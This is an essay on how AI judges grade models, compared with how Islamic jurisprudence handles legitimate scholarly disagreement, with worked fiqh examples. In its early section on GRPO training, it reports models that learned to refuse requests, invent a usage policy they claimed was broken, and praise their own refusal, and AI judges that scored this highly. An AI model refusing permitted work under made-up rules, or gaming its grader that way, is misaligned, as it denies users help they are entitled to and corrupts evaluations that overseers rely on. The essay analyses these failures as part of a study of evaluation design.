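# AI judges and legitimate disagreement in Islamic law

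## What AI judges do and what Islamic law means by legitimate disagreement

An AI judge is a large language model that grades the work of other models. It takes a question and one or more answers and returns a score, a choice between the answers, or a verdict of right or wrong. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a simple program can check a sum but not an essay or a piece of advice.

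Many of the questions in these tests are normative, meaning they are about what somebody ought to do. Well-informed people disagree on some of them, and more information would not settle the disagreement. A judge that has to give scores will handle this disagreement in some way, even if its designers never thought about it. Islamic law is useful for studying the problem because its jurists have spent more than a thousand years working out when experts may differ, what a layperson should do when they differ, and which differences are plain mistakes.

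### How an AI judge works

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats for AI judging. In pointwise scoring, the judge marks a single answer, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it marks the model's answer against a reference answer that the makers of the test stored with the question. The guide recommends a reference especially for factual tasks, where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

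*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges rate answers from 1 to 5, with and without a reference. It inferred from the ratings which of two answers each judge preferred, and compared this with human labellers' preferences. Across eleven open models, average agreement with the humans rose from 67.8% without a reference to 73.6% with one. The benefit depends on the reference being an appropriate standard for the question.

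For longer answers, test designers often write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do, each with a weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual way of adding up the results. The judge says true or false for each criterion, and the score is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

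so that an answer meeting every positive criterion, and no negative one, gets 1. (A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid.)

The same number can serve as a reward in training. Where a program can check the output, as in much of mathematics and coding, the check itself can supply the reward. Elsewhere, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, developers mostly rely on human or AI feedback, and a reward model or an AI judge does the supervising. Both research teams train with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to one question (eight, in both experiments), the judge scores them all, and the training compares each answer with its siblings:

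advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

A model trained this way learns to produce what the judge rewards, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Liu and colleagues found that some of their models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then add a note praising the refusal. AI judges scored these responses highly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small model using this trick beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark.

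AI judges are now in common use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes automated grading in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare models. Cost is a large part of the reason. RAND, the American research institute, found that a judge with a single rubric in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Netflix uses judges to assess the short texts that explain its recommendations. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments these judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026)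 describes AI judges as the primary way to evaluate model safety at scale. Anthropic has its model Claude rank possible responses against a written "constitution" of values, and can use the rankings to train later versions of Claude.

The International Network advises anyone who uses an AI judge to check its verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sensible, but it assumes the humans agree well enough to serve as a check. The Network notes that open-ended tests have many possible correct responses. When the humans disagree, somebody has to decide which of them the judge should match.

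### Fiqh and the people who practise it

Muslim scholars distinguish the sharia, God's law, from fiqh, the fallible human attempt to work out what that law requires. Jurists start from the Qur'an and the Sunna, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, which they know through hadiths, reports of what he said and did. Sunni legal theory adds as sources the consensus of qualified jurists and analogy from a known case to a new one. Jurists of the Twelvers, the largest Shia community, generally reject that kind of analogy and count reason as a source.

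Over time, jurists gathered into schools. A school (madhhab) is a continuing tradition of method and rulings, and its jurists usually argue a good deal among themselves. The four Sunni schools are named after early masters: the Hanafi school after Abu Hanifa (died 767), the Maliki after Malik ibn Anas (died 795), the Shafi'i after al-Shafi'i (died 820) and the Hanbali after Ahmad ibn Hanbal (died 855). Among the Shia, the Twelvers follow the Ja'fari school, named after their sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq. The Zaydis, most of whom live in Yemen, and the Isma'ilis each have their own school.

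Four roles matter for what follows.

- A mujtahid is a jurist qualified to derive rulings from the sources directly. The effort of doing so is ijtihad.
- A mufti answers questions. The answer, a fatwa, is an opinion and does not bind the person who asked.
- A qadi sits in court and rules on a dispute, and the ruling binds the parties.
- A lay follower lacks the training for ijtihad and relies on a scholar or a school.

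One person could fill several of these roles, and many muftis and qadis worked within a school without being mujtahids of the first rank. The English word "judge" can be confusing here because a qadi settles a dispute between two people, while an AI judge grades a text whether or not anyone is in dispute.

### When jurists may differ

Disagreement among jurists is called ikhtilaf in Arabic, and not all of it is legitimate. *Scholarly Differences in Islamic Jurisprudence*, an essay on the website of the scholar Akram Nadwi, gives two main conditions for legitimacy. First, the sources must leave the question open. A jurist may not dissent from a text that is definitive in both its transmission and its meaning. Second, the jurist must be pious and have a command of legal method and Arabic. According to the essay, Malik would not give fatwas until seventy scholars had confirmed that he was fit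 to.

Consensus (ijma') is the other boundary. Once the qualified jurists of a generation have agreed on a ruling, the classical theory treats the question as closed, and later jurists may not reopen it. That Muslims must pray five times a day is a standard example. No school offers a dissenting view on this, and a scholar who announced one would not thereby have created a legitimate disagreement. (Whose agreement counts, and who gets to certify it, is a harder matter, and jurists differ over that too.)

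Qualified jurists reading the same sources sometimes disagree because the language is ambiguous. The Qur'an tells a divorced woman to wait three *quru'* before she remarries, and the Arabic word can mean either menstrual periods or the intervals between them. Hanafis read it as menstrual periods and Malikis and Shafi'is as the intervals, so the length of the wait differs. In other cases, one jurist trusts a hadith that another thinks weak or has never heard. Jurists who agree on a text's wording and authenticity may still interpret it by different principles. For example, they may disagree about whether something the Prophet did once set a rule for everyone or applied only to him.

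Rulings can also depend on circumstances. Al-Shafi'i changed a number of his rulings after he moved from Iraq to Egypt, which the essay attributes to the different society he found there. So even one jurist working from the same sources can reach different answers at different times.

### The funeral prayer for an absent person

A simple example from worship is whether people at home may hold the funeral prayer, without the body, for a Muslim who dies abroad.

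*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) includes the question in FiqhQA, a set of test questions with a separate reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools. The prayer is prescribed according to the Shafi'i and Hanbali answers, but not according to the Hanafi and Maliki ones, meaning that those two schools do not count it as part of the worship the law lays down.

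Both sides argue from the same event. The Negus (Najashi in Arabic) was the Christian king of Abyssinia who sheltered early Muslim refugees and, in Muslim tradition, accepted Islam. As the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia relates the hadith, the Prophet announced the king's death on the day it happened, went out to the prayer ground, lined people up in rows, and said "God is great" four times, as in a funeral prayer. The hadith's authenticity is not at issue, because it appears in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, the two that Sunnis trust most.

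Hanafis and Malikis reply that the Prophet had a privilege here that nobody else has. Some Hanafis even deny that the Negus was absent in the relevant sense. Azam, in *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?*, cites the fifteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Humam, who held that the king's bier was miraculously raised into the Prophet's presence. On his account, the Prophet could see the body, though the people behind him could not, so this was an ordinary funeral prayer. Azam also mentions a reading on which "prayer" in the report means only a supplication from afar.

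Shafi'is and Hanbalis answer that Muslims should follow the Prophet's example by default. Anyone who says an act was his alone must give evidence, and they see none. IslamQA's *Can You Offer The Funeral Prayer in Absentia?* quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, who thought the other side had no valid answer to the Negus report. The main disagreement is whether the burden of proof falls on those who say an act of the Prophet was special to him or on those who say it was general, and the hadith does not settle this.

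Positions also vary within the schools. The passages that IslamQA collects attribute four to Ahmad ibn Hanbal alone: that the prayer is prescribed for any absent person, that it is not permitted, that it is only for someone over whom nobody has yet prayed, and that it is only for a person of special merit. The first became the majority view among Hanbalis, but Ibn Taymiyya, probably the most famous Hanbali, preferred the third. The schools also differ in degree. Azam reports that Hanbalis permit the prayer while Shafi'is recommend it. A reference answer that gives each school one or two sentences already simplifies these positions.

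Now give the question to an AI judge. Atif and colleagues have their judge compare the model's answer with the reference answer, say whether it is correct, and rate how close the two are: 1 if they contradict each other, 2 if they agree in some respects and disagree in others, 3 if they mean the same. In FiqhQA this is fair, because the model is told which school to answer for. But suppose the question arrives without a school, as it easily might from an ordinary user, and the test stores a single reference answer. Taken literally, the instructions of Atif and colleagues would then give these results:

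| The model's answer | Reference answer: not prescribed | Reference answer: prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| "It is not prescribed; the Prophet's prayer for the Negus was special to him." | 3 | 1 |
| "It is prescribed; the Prophet prayed for the Negus." | 1 | 3 |
| "Hanafis and Malikis say no; Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes." | 2 | 2 |
| "I don't know." | abstained | abstained |

These ratings are deduced from the scale, and nobody has measured them. A judge with a Hanafi reference would give a correct statement of Shafi'i law the lowest mark, the same as a real error. No judge would give full marks to an answer that accurately describes the whole disagreement. Atif and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem. Under their scheme, an answer with extra relevant information may earn only a 2, and they leave open whether it deserves a 3.

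The harm would grow in training. Suppose a model gives eight equally well-written answers to the question, four saying "prescribed" (the Shafi'i answer) and four "not prescribed" (the Hanafi answer), and a judge with a Hanafi reference scores the first group 0 and the second group 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1, and the model moves towards the Hanafi answer. If the judge instead takes only a tenth of a point off the Shafi'i answers, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, but the advantages are still −1 and +1 because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Only a judge that scores both groups equally would avoid moving the model towards either answer.

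The designers could instruct the judge to accept the other schools, but the instruction may not work. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 AI judges definitions of safety that differed from the ones they had learned in training, and found that the judges were broadly unlikely to change their verdicts. Safety is a different subject from ritual law, so this finding is only a reason to test the instruction.

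### Three responses to a disagreement

When qualified people disagree on a question, a respondent can choose one answer, present several, or defer. Human authorities do all three, often in a single reply.

Choosing means saying which view is right, or at least stronger. IslamQA does this at the end of its survey. It concludes that the prayer is prescribed, then narrows the options to the two restricted views, which prescribe it only for someone over whom nobody has prayed or only for someone who benefited the Muslims. This conclusion matches none of the four reference answers in FiqhQA.

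Presenting several positions means laying them out and saying who holds them, without ranking them. The Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, from which Atif and colleagues drew their rulings, does this for the schools' positions. Azam partly answers from one school and partly presents several. He gives the Hanafi ruling under a Hanafi heading, then tells the reader what Hanbalis and Shafi'is hold and asks the reader to respect them.

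A model defers when it leaves the decision to somebody else, which it can do by answering "I don't know" or by referring the user to a scholar of the user's own school. It may defer because it lacks the answer or because it treats the question as someone else's to settle, and these reasons need different tests.

None of the three is right for every question. Someone who asks whether the five daily prayers are obligatory should get one answer, and a survey of opinion would mislead them. The funeral prayer is a useful example because it is harder.

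### Answering a user and grading an answer

The question "what should the AI do?" combines two questions that this report has so far treated as one: what a model should say to a user, and what a judge should count as a good answer when it grades that model. People who debate pluralism in AI easily confuse the two, which causes trouble because the three responses mean different things in each setting.

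A judge that accepts any answer correctly stating the position of a recognised school allows for several answers, yet every model it grades might choose just one and get full marks. A judge that requires a complete survey of the four schools has a single reference answer, like any other strict judge, although it looks more open-minded. It would fail a plain Hanafi reply to a user who said she was a Hanafi. Deferring also means different things for models and judges. A model that defers tells the user to ask someone else, whereas a judge that defers returns no score and passes the answer to a human grader. A judge can therefore give a confident high mark to a model that declined to answer.

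Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) shows the separation in practice. It first lists how Claude should behave with users, including keeping unsolicited political opinions to itself and trying to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It gives the grading criteria separately. The test sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same contested topic from opposing political sides. An AI judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) then rates whether both sides got equally good help, whether the replies acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

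This judge doesn't need to know which side is right about health care or gun control, because it compares how the model treats one side with how it treats the other. Claude Opus 4.1 got 95% for even-handedness, although only 46% of its responses acknowledged an opposing view. The two scores can differ because a model that writes a one-sided essay on request is still fair if it would write an equally good one for the opponents. Anthropic was still testing for political even-handedness in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

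The method needs changes before it can be applied to fiqh. Equal treatment of two political camps does not show that either essay is accurate, and a judge of Islamic law has to detect when a model attributes the Hanafi view to al-Shafi'i. It also cannot treat every two opposed claims as respectable positions, since some claims contradict a definitive text or a consensus. It needs some information about which answers are legitimate. For the funeral prayer, this includes at least the four schools' positions and the restricted views that Ibn Taymiyya and others defended.

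## The case for choosing one answer

An imam with an accurate list of positions on the funeral prayer may still not know whether to hold the prayer this Friday. The need for an answer is more pressing in other areas of law. A couple has to know whether they are married, and a lender has to know whether a court will enforce a debt. The jurists who wanted officials to give one answer mostly accepted that rival answers were legitimate. They argued that somebody has to choose, and that people are safer when the choice follows a rule that outsiders can check.

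Al-Baji (died 1081), a Maliki jurist from Muslim Spain, told two stories about what can happen when jurists don't have to follow one answer. In one, a Maliki jurist used to say that whenever a friend had a case in court, friendship required him to base his fatwa on whichever of the school's opinions suited the friend. In the other, a man returned from a journey to find that several respected jurists had given fatwas against his interests. They told him they hadn't known the case was his, and gave him new fatwas in his favour. Both times the jurists could find support in the school's own tradition, so checking the fatwas against the books wouldn't have exposed the favouritism.

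Some jurists defended free choice among a school's conflicting opinions (takhyir), provided that the official chose in good faith. Fadel (2023), in *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity*, reports that later Malikis and Shafi'is thought free choice fit legal theory better but rejected it for a practical reason, which was that nobody could test whether a given choice was made in good faith. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, a fourteenth-century Maliki, wanted each judge to stay with one doctrine because a judge who switches looks partial to one of the litigants. The argument is strong because it works even if nobody knows which opinion is true.

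### How a jurist prefers one view

Jurists call the weighing of conflicting evidence or opinions, and the choice of the stronger, tarjih. A mujtahid who finds two texts in conflict would typically go through these steps:

1. Check that both texts are reliable enough to count and that they really address the same question.
2. Try to reconcile them, for instance by reading one as a general rule and the other as an exception.
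3. If that fails, find out whether one came later and replaced the other (abrogation).
4. If the dates do not help, weigh the texts. A better chain of transmission counts in a text's favour, as does clearer wording, a narrator who witnessed the event, or support from other evidence.
5. If the two still balance, suspend judgement or look for other evidence.

Strictly, tarjih is step 4. The order also varies, and Hanafi theorists usually put abrogation and weighing ahead of reconciliation.

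Ibn Taymiyya's position on the funeral prayer shows how much step 2 can resolve. The Prophet prayed for the Negus but is not known to have done so for the many companions who died far from him. Both facts make sense if the prayer is only for someone over whom nobody has yet prayed, since the Negus died among Christians. The Hanafi reading, that the Prophet had a special privilege, also fits both facts. The method sets out what a jurist should examine and in what order, but two careful jurists can still reach different conclusions.

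Most muftis and judges lacked the training to do this with the Qur'an and hadith, so they weighed the opinions of their own school instead. Fadel explains that a mujtahid has to ask what God's rule is, whereas a follower of Malik only has to find out what Malik's rule was, and other Malikis can say whether he got that right. Sadeghi similarly concluded that premodern jurists typically worked from the precedents of their school and not from scripture.

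### How each school fixed its opinion

Establishing Malik's rule took some work. More than a hundred students transmitted his opinions, he changed his mind on some questions, and the students disagreed about what he had taught. One of them, Ibn al-Qasim, said it was as if he and his fellow student Ashhab had studied with different scholars.

Later Malikis solved the problem by ranking the opinions. Ibn al-Qasim's opinion in the *Mudawwana*, a ninth-century collection, came first. The opinions of Malik's other students in the same book came next, ahead of anything Ibn al-Qasim had said elsewhere. They reasoned that Ibn al-Qasim had probably preserved Malik's final view on a question, and that a jurist's final view cancels his earlier ones. This ranking produced the school's *mashhur*, or established opinion. In the thirteenth century, Ibn al-Hajib wrote a handbook that labelled this opinion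 and graded the others. In the fourteenth, Khalil ibn Ishaq wrote a shorter one that in principle gave only the established opinion, but where the school had never settled a question, he wrote "opinions" or marked a disagreement.

The Shafi'is had a similar rule about dates. The opinions al-Shafi'i formed in Egypt replaced his earlier ones from Iraq, except on some twenty questions where, by the jurist Ibn al-Salah's count, Shafi'is still preferred the old view. Two thirteenth-century handbooks, by al-Nawawi and al-Baydawi, marked which opinions carried the school's authority. They used the same two technical terms with opposite meanings, which suggests that the vocabulary was new. Hanafis gave priority to the books in which al-Shaybani, a student of Abu Hanifa, had recorded the doctrine of the school's founders, and later relied on manuals such as al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*. Among Hanbalis,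 al-Mardawi did much of the sorting of opinions in the fifteenth century. There were many to sort, as the four positions on the funeral prayer attributed to Ahmad ibn Hanbal suggest.

These relied-upon opinions constrained junior officials more than senior ones. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (1229–1285) described three grades of jurist. Those who had studied only the introductory books could answer questions only about the exact cases in them. They could not even apply the books' general rules, because a more advanced book might contain an exception. Those who knew the range of the school's opinions had to give the established one. Only those who had also mastered legal theory could answer new questions.

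Historians disagree about how much this achieved. Noel Coulson, a historian of Islamic law, argued that where revelation was unclear, each qadi chose the rule according to his conscience, so uniformity was foreign to the system. Fadel replies that this describes a judge who is a mujtahid. Maliki doctrine required ordinary judges to follow the established opinion, and many jurists treated a ruling that departed from it as void. Fadel's argument is stronger on what the jurists wanted, but legal manuals cannot show how often courts complied.

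### What a court ruling settles

A relied-upon opinion sets the answer an official should give, but it does not oblige followers of other schools to accept that answer, as a court ruling does within limits. Yusob and Ali (2024), in *Judicial Judgement in Islamic Judiciary*, note that people sometimes confuse rulings with fatwas because the reasons in a judgment are full of jurisprudence. In his treatise on the difference, translated by Fadel as *The criterion for distinguishing legal opinions from judicial rulings* (2017), al-Qarafi compares the mufti to a chief judge's translator, who must report what the chief judge says, and the qadi to the chief judge's deputy, who has authority to decide a case himself.

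Hanafi law accepts the marriage of an adult woman who marries without a guardian, and the other three Sunni schools do not. Before any lawsuit, a Shafi'i mufti may tell such a couple that their marriage is invalid. If the dispute then reaches a Hanafi qadi who upholds the marriage, the mufti must treat the couple as married. The maxim for this is that the judge's ruling ends the disagreement (*hukm al-hakim yarfa' al-khilaf*).

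It ends the disagreement about this marriage. It does not make the Hanafi view correct, and the mufti has not lost the argument. If another woman asks him tomorrow whether she may marry without a guardian, he will say no, as before. (A later judge may overturn a ruling on a few grounds, such as a conflict with a definitive text.)

Older jurists had held that a ruling bound people outwardly but could not change what was right or wrong for them before God. Al-Qarafi thought a ruling also settled the moral question for that case. Otherwise the couple might be legally married but believe they were sinning every day. He held that courts could rule on disputes over worldly interests, but not on legal theory or worship. On worship, a jurist could only give a fatwa, so no qadi could have ended the disagreement about the funeral prayer.

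### Attempts to make the law uniform

Ibn al-Muqaffa' (died about 756), a Persian secretary who served the early Abbasid caliphs, addressed a treatise to the caliph al-Mansur proposing that the caliph settle all similar cases at once, rather than one ruling at a time. According to Ridwan, Bisri and Septiadi (2023), in *Interpretation of taqnîn al-ahkâm by Ibn Al-Muqaffa’*, he wanted to stop judges from ruling differently on the same case. The caliph would review the conflicting doctrines and the reasons for each, decide between them, and issue his decisions as a single code that no judge could contradict. Later caliphs could revise it.

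The plan was attractive because litigants in Basra and Kufa would face the same law, and somebody would have the power to correct mistakes. But the content of the law would depend on the ruler. Zaman (1997), in *The Caliphs, the ʿUlamāʾ, and the Law*, reads the treatise as making religious scholars functionaries of the caliph. *Islam without Fuqahāʾ* (2022), by the historian Najm al-Din Yousefi, likewise argues that the code would have reunited political and legal authority and reduced the power of private jurists. Nobody knows whether al-Mansur ever saw the proposal, and its benefits and dangers were never tested.

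Muslims who defend legal diversity often tell a story about the same caliph. In the story, al-Mansur wanted to impose Malik's views on everybody by making his book, the *Muwatta'*, the basis of legal decisions throughout the empire, but Malik talked him out of it. He argued that the regions had followed their own practices for too long for anyone to harmonise them.

The story may not be true. The earliest surviving source for the caliph asking Malik to compile the book is probably a history by 'Abd al-Malik ibn Habib, who died in 852, more than half a century after Malik. Other versions appear in later works. Zaman thinks we can't be certain that the reports are authentic. Malik's admirers had a motive to say that a caliph had thought him the greatest jurist alive, and later Sunnis had a motive to show him respecting disagreement. Even if the story is a legend, it is evidence of what the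 people who repeated it thought. Zaman takes it to mean that no one, however eminent, had the authority to draw up a code and give it the force of law. Without such a code, a litigant's rights would continue to depend on where he lived.

From 1265, under Sultan Baybars, Mamluk Cairo tried a compromise by having four chief judges, one for each Sunni school. *Legal Diversity at the Late Mamlūk Court* (Mauder, 2021) explains that the chief judges and their subordinates had to follow the predominant view of their own school. Anyone who knew a judge's school and its books could therefore predict the ruling fairly well. People could also choose their judge. An owner who wanted to marry his male slave to a free woman went to a Hanbali, because judges of the other schools would not approve the marriage. A creditor who wanted to imprison a debtor who claimed to be bankrupt went to a Hanafi. The judges'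 appointment documents listed such specialities, so the authorities evidently accepted the practice.

Historians dispute why Baybars did this. Quadri (2021) lists explanations including refugees from the Mongol invasions and a wish to contain the Shafi'i establishment. Daniel (2017), in *Scholarship in "Plain English"*, summarises an article in which Sherman Jackson stresses the sultan's need for legitimacy after fighting his way to power. Rapoport (2003), in *Legal Diversity in the Age of Taqlid*, argues that the purpose was to create a legal system that was both uniform and flexible. Whatever the motive, the arrangement produced uniformity within each school and flexibility between them.

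The flexibility mostly helped whoever got to choose the court. A creditor could look for the one school that would jail his debtor. The military elite benefited especially. They used Hanbali judges to approve sales of endowed property that the other schools held illegal, and although most of them were Hanafis, they followed Shafi'i law when they wanted to eat horse meat. Mauder describes how Sultan al-Ghawri (reigned 1501–1516) learned about the differences between the schools at evening gatherings with senior judges. He once asked when a Muslim counts as having abandoned prayer, which was a punishable offence. A Hanafi jurist answered that it takes six missed prayers in Hanafi law, two in Hanbali law and one in Shafi'i law. The sultan seems to have applied the lenient Hanafi standard to most people, and the harsher Maliki standard to those who also made explicit statements of unbelief. So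 the established opinions stopped judges from choosing among doctrines, but a ruler could still do so.

The Ottoman Empire put its civil law, mostly on Hanafi lines, into the numbered articles of the Mecelle (1869–1876), which did not cover worship. The code opens with 99 legal maxims (Kadous 2026, *Islamic Reflections on Anthropic's Constitution*). Some of its provisions survived in successor states into the 1970s. A judge no longer had to reconstruct the right opinion from centuries of commentary, and a merchant who was not a scholar could look up the rule. The code also allowed the sultan to order judges to follow one jurist's opinion on a disputed question, and a judge under such an order could not apply another.

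The jurists bore much of the harm. The Mecelle was part of the Tanzimat, the nineteenth-century Ottoman reforms. Fadel (2009), reviewing a book by the legal scholar Noah Feldman, reports Feldman's view that the Tanzimat had disastrous effects and that jurists had held a privileged position under the older constitutional order. Feldman criticises the reforms as a whole, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the code. Still, once the state issues the authoritative text, it no longer needs independent scholars to say what the law is.

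### A single verdict from an AI judge

The practical case for a single answer applies fairly directly to AI judges, although this is an inference, not a claim from the legal literature. A judge with one reference answer per question gives similar answers similar marks, and is easy to check. An auditor can read the reference, look at a sample of verdicts, and count how often the judge departed from it. If the judge may accept any answer it rates as reasonable, the auditor faces the problem in al-Baji's stories. Each verdict is defensible, and nobody can tell whether the judge is favouring, for example, answers that sound like its own.

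A fixed standard also gives training a consistent signal. In the earlier example, the model gave eight answers about the funeral prayer, four Hanafi and four Shafi'i. If the judge picks a Hanafi or a Shafi'i reference at random each time, the Hanafi answers get an advantage of +1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half. The average is zero, so the model learns only noise. With one reference, it learns one position and gives it consistently.

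The signal is usable because the standard stays the same, and a standard can stay the same while accepting more than one answer, so this argument supports choosing one answer less than it first appears to. Suppose seven of the eight answers correctly state the view of some recognised school and the eighth attributes the Hanafi view to al-Shafi'i. A judge that gives 1 to the seven and 0 to the eighth produces advantages of about +0.38 and −2.65. The model learns to avoid the error without learning to prefer a school. Accepting several answers does take more work, though, because somebody has to write and maintain a longer list of them.

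Another argument for giving a single verdict comes from legal theory. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies two theories of law to AI alignment. One is from the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles or an ambulance. Judges have to decide these cases, and each decision guides the next, so the rule's meaning gradually becomes definite. If a judge said only that reasonable people disagree about bicycles, a cyclist still wouldn't know whether riding in the park was allowed.

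The other theory comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observes that people can agree on what to do in a particular case while disagreeing about why. He calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", and they mean that a verdict need not impose a single philosophy. Caputo suggests using this idea in AI training. When people endorse a principle such as fairness, a model would generate cases, and they would say which ones fit what they meant. Researchers would then look for cases on which people with different principles reach the same decision. Caputo had not tested the idea, and warns that a model might generate mostly typical cases and miss the unusual ones.

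Islamic law has a good example of such an agreement. Fadel discusses a fatwa by the Shafi'i jurist Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, who told a merchant to obey a new price-control regulation that the merchant believed was unlawful. Maliki law permits price controls, so the ruler could have issued the regulation in good faith, and the merchant committed no sin by giving up a right to charge more. The merchant could still think the regulation wrong while agreeing with the ruler that he should follow it.

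The method fails where the disagreement is about the outcome itself and not just the reasons for it. On the funeral prayer, for example, a Hanafi stays at home and a Shafi'i prays.

### One judge for many developers

The most serious objection to a single verdict is that it can affect people outside the original dispute. When the Hanafi qadi upholds the marriage, the Shafi'i mufti defers to him only on that couple. But if an AI judge's scores are used to train a model, the judge's preference affects the model's answers to everyone who asks later. Those people were not parties to the dispute, and many will never know it existed. A training reward therefore looks less like a ruling, in al-Qarafi's sense, and, although it needs no caliph's approval, more like an article of the code that Ibn al-Muqaffa' wanted.

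The problem grows when many developers use the same judge. If ten developers each train a model to answer the funeral question, and each uses a separate judge that is equally likely to favour either answer, the chance that all ten models favour the same answer is 1 in 512. If they share one judge, all ten are certain to agree. An average of five models favour each answer in both cases, so sharing a judge does not make any given model more likely to be wrong. But if the shared judge is wrong, all ten models are wrong, and a user who consults a second model gets the same answer again. Real judges are not independent, because developers train them on similar data, so using several would help less than this example suggests.

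Kadous considers a related worry behind Claude's reticence on contested political topics, that a system talking to millions of people a day could make their views more alike. He accepts the worry but argues that it should not extend to questions on which qualified authorities have converged. He would have Claude say plainly that the benefits of vaccines outweigh their risks, by analogy with consensus in Islamic law. That seems right. Giving millions of people the same answer does little harm when the question really is settled, but the objection still applies to open questions such as the funeral prayer.

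Defenders of a single answer can reply that variety also harms people. A person facing a court, or a student whose essay a model will grade, wants to know the standard beforehand. In *The Islamic Legal Tradition* (2012), the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl refuses to describe Islamic law as *qadi justice*, an old European label for judges who supposedly decide each case as they please. He says that jurists developed their methods partly to support accountability and predictability. An extreme case shows why predictability mattered. Al-Ghazali (died 1111) held that if a man marries on the strength of a mujtahid's opinion, and the mujtahid later decides that such marriages are invalid, the man must divorce his wife. Fadel concludes that a stable law has to rest on the opinions of dead jurists, because living ones can change their minds.

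A developer who replaces one version of an AI judge with the next may unintentionally change its preferences on thousands of questions, and a written reference answer would prevent some of that. Predictability is therefore a good reason not to leave a judge to its own unstated preferences, but it does not show that everyone should use the same judge or that the reference should contain only one answer. Predictability also depends on publication. Khalil's handbook was available to anyone who could read it, while a model that has absorbed a preference in training may apply it consistently and still surprise the people it grades. Caputo cites a related finding that a model given only a general principle interprets it through its own opaque sense of the words.

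The Mamluk system provided predictability through four published doctrines. A plaintiff in Cairo who disliked the Shafi'i rule could take his case to a judge who followed another doctrine. Users don't have that choice if their model was trained using the only AI judge in general use.

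## The case for presenting several answers

Jurists who wanted officials to follow one opinion still carefully recorded the opinions they rejected, in a genre devoted to legal disagreement (*'ilm al-khilaf*). One of its best-known works is *Bidayat al-Mujtahid* by Ibn Rushd (Averroes, 1126–1198), a Maliki qadi and philosopher from Córdoba. According to *The Introduction to Ibn Rushd's Bidāyat al-Mujtahid* (1994), he covers the main differences between the Sunni schools and tries to explain the principles behind them.

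An entry in Ibn Rushd's book typically starts with what the jurists agree on. According to islam.wiki, he then gives each disputed position with its supporters and their evidence, and explains what caused the dispute. One side may have doubted a hadith, read an ambiguous word differently, or thought that one text had abrogated another. The book was meant to train jurists. A student who knows why Malik and al-Shafi'i disagreed, and not just what they concluded, can work out what each would probably say about a new case.

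Ibn Taymiyya wrote about the causes of disagreement to defend the great jurists, whom people in his day were attacking for opinions that seemed to contradict the Prophet. In *The Removal of Blame from the Great Imams* (*Raf' al-Malam*, translated 2007), he replied that none of these jurists would have contradicted the Prophet on purpose. He argued that a jurist whose opinion conflicts with an authentic hadith must have had one of three excuses: he did not believe the Prophet had said it, he did not think it applied to the question, or he thought a later ruling had replaced it.

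Ibn Taymiyya thought that the early jurist had most often never heard the hadith. Even Abu Bakr, the first caliph and one of the Prophet's closest companions, did not know what share a grandmother inherits until two other companions told him that the Prophet had given a grandmother a sixth. 'Umar, the second caliph, thought a widow had no claim on the compensation paid for her husband's killing until a governor wrote to him that the Prophet had ruled otherwise. Some later scholars allowed for this by giving an opinion and adding that they would drop it if a certain hadith to the contrary proved authentic.

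### What the reasons add

One of Ibn Taymiyya's examples concerns a woman whose husband dies while she is pregnant. Arranged in roughly the order that Ibn Rushd used, it looks like this:

- **Agreed:** A widow must wait before she remarries. The Qur'an gives widows a wait of four months and ten days, and elsewhere tells pregnant women to wait until they give birth.
- **Disputed:** How long does a pregnant widow wait?
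- **Positions:** 'Ali and Ibn 'Abbas, two of the Prophet's companions, said she waits for the longer of the two periods. The four Sunni schools say her wait ends when she gives birth.
- **Evidence:** Waiting for the longer period satisfies both verses. On the other side, the Prophet told a pregnant widow named Subay'a that her wait lasted until she delivered.
- **Cause:** The report about Subay'a had not reached 'Ali and Ibn 'Abbas.

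A reader would learn from a bare list that some jurists require a pregnant widow to wait for the longer period and others require her to wait only until the birth. The full entry also lets the reader work out when the disagreement matters. If she is two months pregnant when her husband dies, she will give birth about seven months later, and her waiting period ends on the same date under both positions. If she gives birth two weeks after his death, she can remarry then under one position but must wait almost four more months under the other.

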